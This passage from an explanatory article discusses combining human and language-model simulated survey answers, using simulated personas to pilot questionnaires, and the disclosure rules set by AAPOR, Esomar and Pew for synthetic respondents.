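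The correction brings a simulation closer to what people would answer, so it keeps any exaggeration in what people report, such as false claims to have voted. There are no human answers to correct with for people in the past or for experiments too dangerous to run.

### Gains in real studies

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) turned the correction into a way of planning studies, which they call the mixed subjects design. A researcher can work out which mix of human and simulated answers gives the most precise estimate for a given budget, based on what each kind of answer costs and how well the model predicts people.

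In a test on moral dilemmas reported by Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones to estimate how various factors influenced the decisions. The combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers from each of two large social surveys and gained up to 14 per cent. When estimating a simple average, a correlation of about 0.35 between human and simulated answers would produce gains of this size.

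A gain of this size can still save money. Suppose each person costs $5 and each simulated answer costs one cent. At a correlation of 0.35, 400 people and 10,000 simulated respondents give about as much precision as 453 people alone. The researcher saves $265 on 53 interviews and spends $104 on 10,400 simulated answers, which include one for each of the 400 people. The net saving of about $160 is 7 per cent of what 453 interviews would cost. That might justify the added complexity in a large health trial, but perhaps not in a small academic study.

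Better models should increase the gain from adding simulated answers to human data, but only up to a point, because people are partly inconsistent and their view on one political issue may reveal little about their view on another. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to measure a model's errors would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. For example, if 400 people are already enough to answer the question, the researcher doesn't need simulated answers that raise the precision to that of 450 people.

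A better prompt or fine-tuned model increases the correlation between simulated answers and people's answers, and the correction removes the bias that remains. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes Krsteski and colleagues' results as showing that these methods complement one another.

### Piloting a study before people take it

Researchers can avoid relying on simulated answers as evidence by using them only to prepare a study. People then supply all the final data, so a bad simulation wastes time or leads to a worse design, but its answers do not enter the results.

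The benefit depends on what the researcher wants from the pilot. Using simulations to predict which experiments will work is risky because models produce too many significant effects. The models in Cui and colleagues' replication reproduced up to 81 per cent of main effects, but according to Hullman and colleagues, they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

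Suppose 10 of a researcher's 100 ideas would work and both of those rates apply. About 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones would pass the simulated test. Only about 10 per cent of the ideas that passed would work, the same as if she picked ideas at random. This is a pessimistic case, because some effects that were not significant in people may still be real. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect might also work better than testing whether each is significant. But small effects are hard to screen by any method. Manning and colleagues' simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller ones.

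Simulated pilots are also a poor basis for deciding how many people to recruit, since simulated answers vary too little. They are more promising for finding faults in the questions. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, built a system to find questions that people could interpret in different ways. It analyzes the reasoning a language model writes before answering, largely without regard to how closely the answers match real people's.

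A researcher gives the system a draft study and describes the people she wants to recruit. The system creates 50 personas, each with a biography written without reference to the study. An open language model then works through the questions as each persona. Another component reads the model's reasoning and lists topics the study has missed and errors in its questions. The researcher decides which criticisms to accept, and the system revises the draft.

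One draft question asked how often in the past 30 days people had encountered online content made or modified with AI. A persona who knew little about AI reasoned that she might not recognise such content and answered "rarely". Another, who knew a lot about it, expected to notice more and answered "often". The answers therefore depended on how much AI content people recognise as well as how much they see. The revised version asked how often people came across content that they *believed* AI had created or modified.

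This is useful even if the personas aren't realistic, because once a researcher has seen the two readings, she can judge for herself whether the question is ambiguous. Written reasoning has a known weakness, in that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, but that doesn't matter here because the reasoning only has to contain an interpretation that a real person might share.

Hazra and colleagues compared the system's criticisms with those from human pilot studies and from a language model that read the design without simulating anyone. The simulations produced more new and high-quality criticisms than the human pilots at a similar or lower cost. Twelve experienced researchers who tried the system on their own studies found it useful, and its criticisms often matched problems they had discovered only through human pilots or further interviews.

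These results are encouraging for a modest use, but they concern the quality of the criticisms, not whether the revised studies produced better data. A persona may misunderstand a question in a way no real person would, which wastes a few minutes of the researcher's time. A more serious risk is that she takes a lack of criticism as proof that the questions are clear. People may misread a question in ways that no persona did, so a small human pilot is still worthwhile.

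### What pollsters will accept

A task force commissioned by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) also treats piloting as safer than replacement. Its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), rates synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. It distinguishes between using them to test a questionnaire, to fill gaps in human data and to replace respondents altogether. Filling gaps becomes riskier when the human sample contains few or no people of the kind being simulated. Replacing everyone is riskiest, because no human data remain to reveal the errors.

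They also suspect that models are least accurate at simulating the groups that cost the most to survey. If so, simulation will look like it saves the most money where its results are worst. They advise researchers not to assume that a model that does well at one task will do well at another, or that its performance will stay the same, since developers often update models without notice.

AAPOR's members wrote some of these distinctions into their rules in June 2026. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only humans count as participants or respondents, and researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. They must identify any simulated cases, explain how they generated them and state how many human responses they collected. They must also disclose what they used AI for and how people checked its output. *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026),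 AAPOR's list for organisations in its transparency programme, also requires those organisations to explain how they generated any simulated responses.

For the study with 400 people and 10,000 simulated respondents, a researcher who follows the code would have to report 400 human responses and say that the rest were simulated. She could not present the result as a poll of 10,400 people. But disclosure doesn't make an estimate accurate, and the code sets no standard of accuracy for simulated answers. Because results can change so much with the settings, readers would also benefit from knowing how many prompts and models the researcher tried before settling on the ones she used.

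The market research industry has also updated its international code. The 2025 revision, by the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association Esomar, explicitly covers synthetic data and synthetic personas, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*.

Pew Research Center goes further than AAPOR's code requires. In the center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, says that Pew interviews only real people and has tested simulated respondents only to learn about them, never for its published findings. Kennedy accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but regards asking real people for their views as part of the purpose of polling. Polls let people tell their leaders about hardships and what they want the government to do, and even a perfectly accurate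 simulation would not give them that opportunity.
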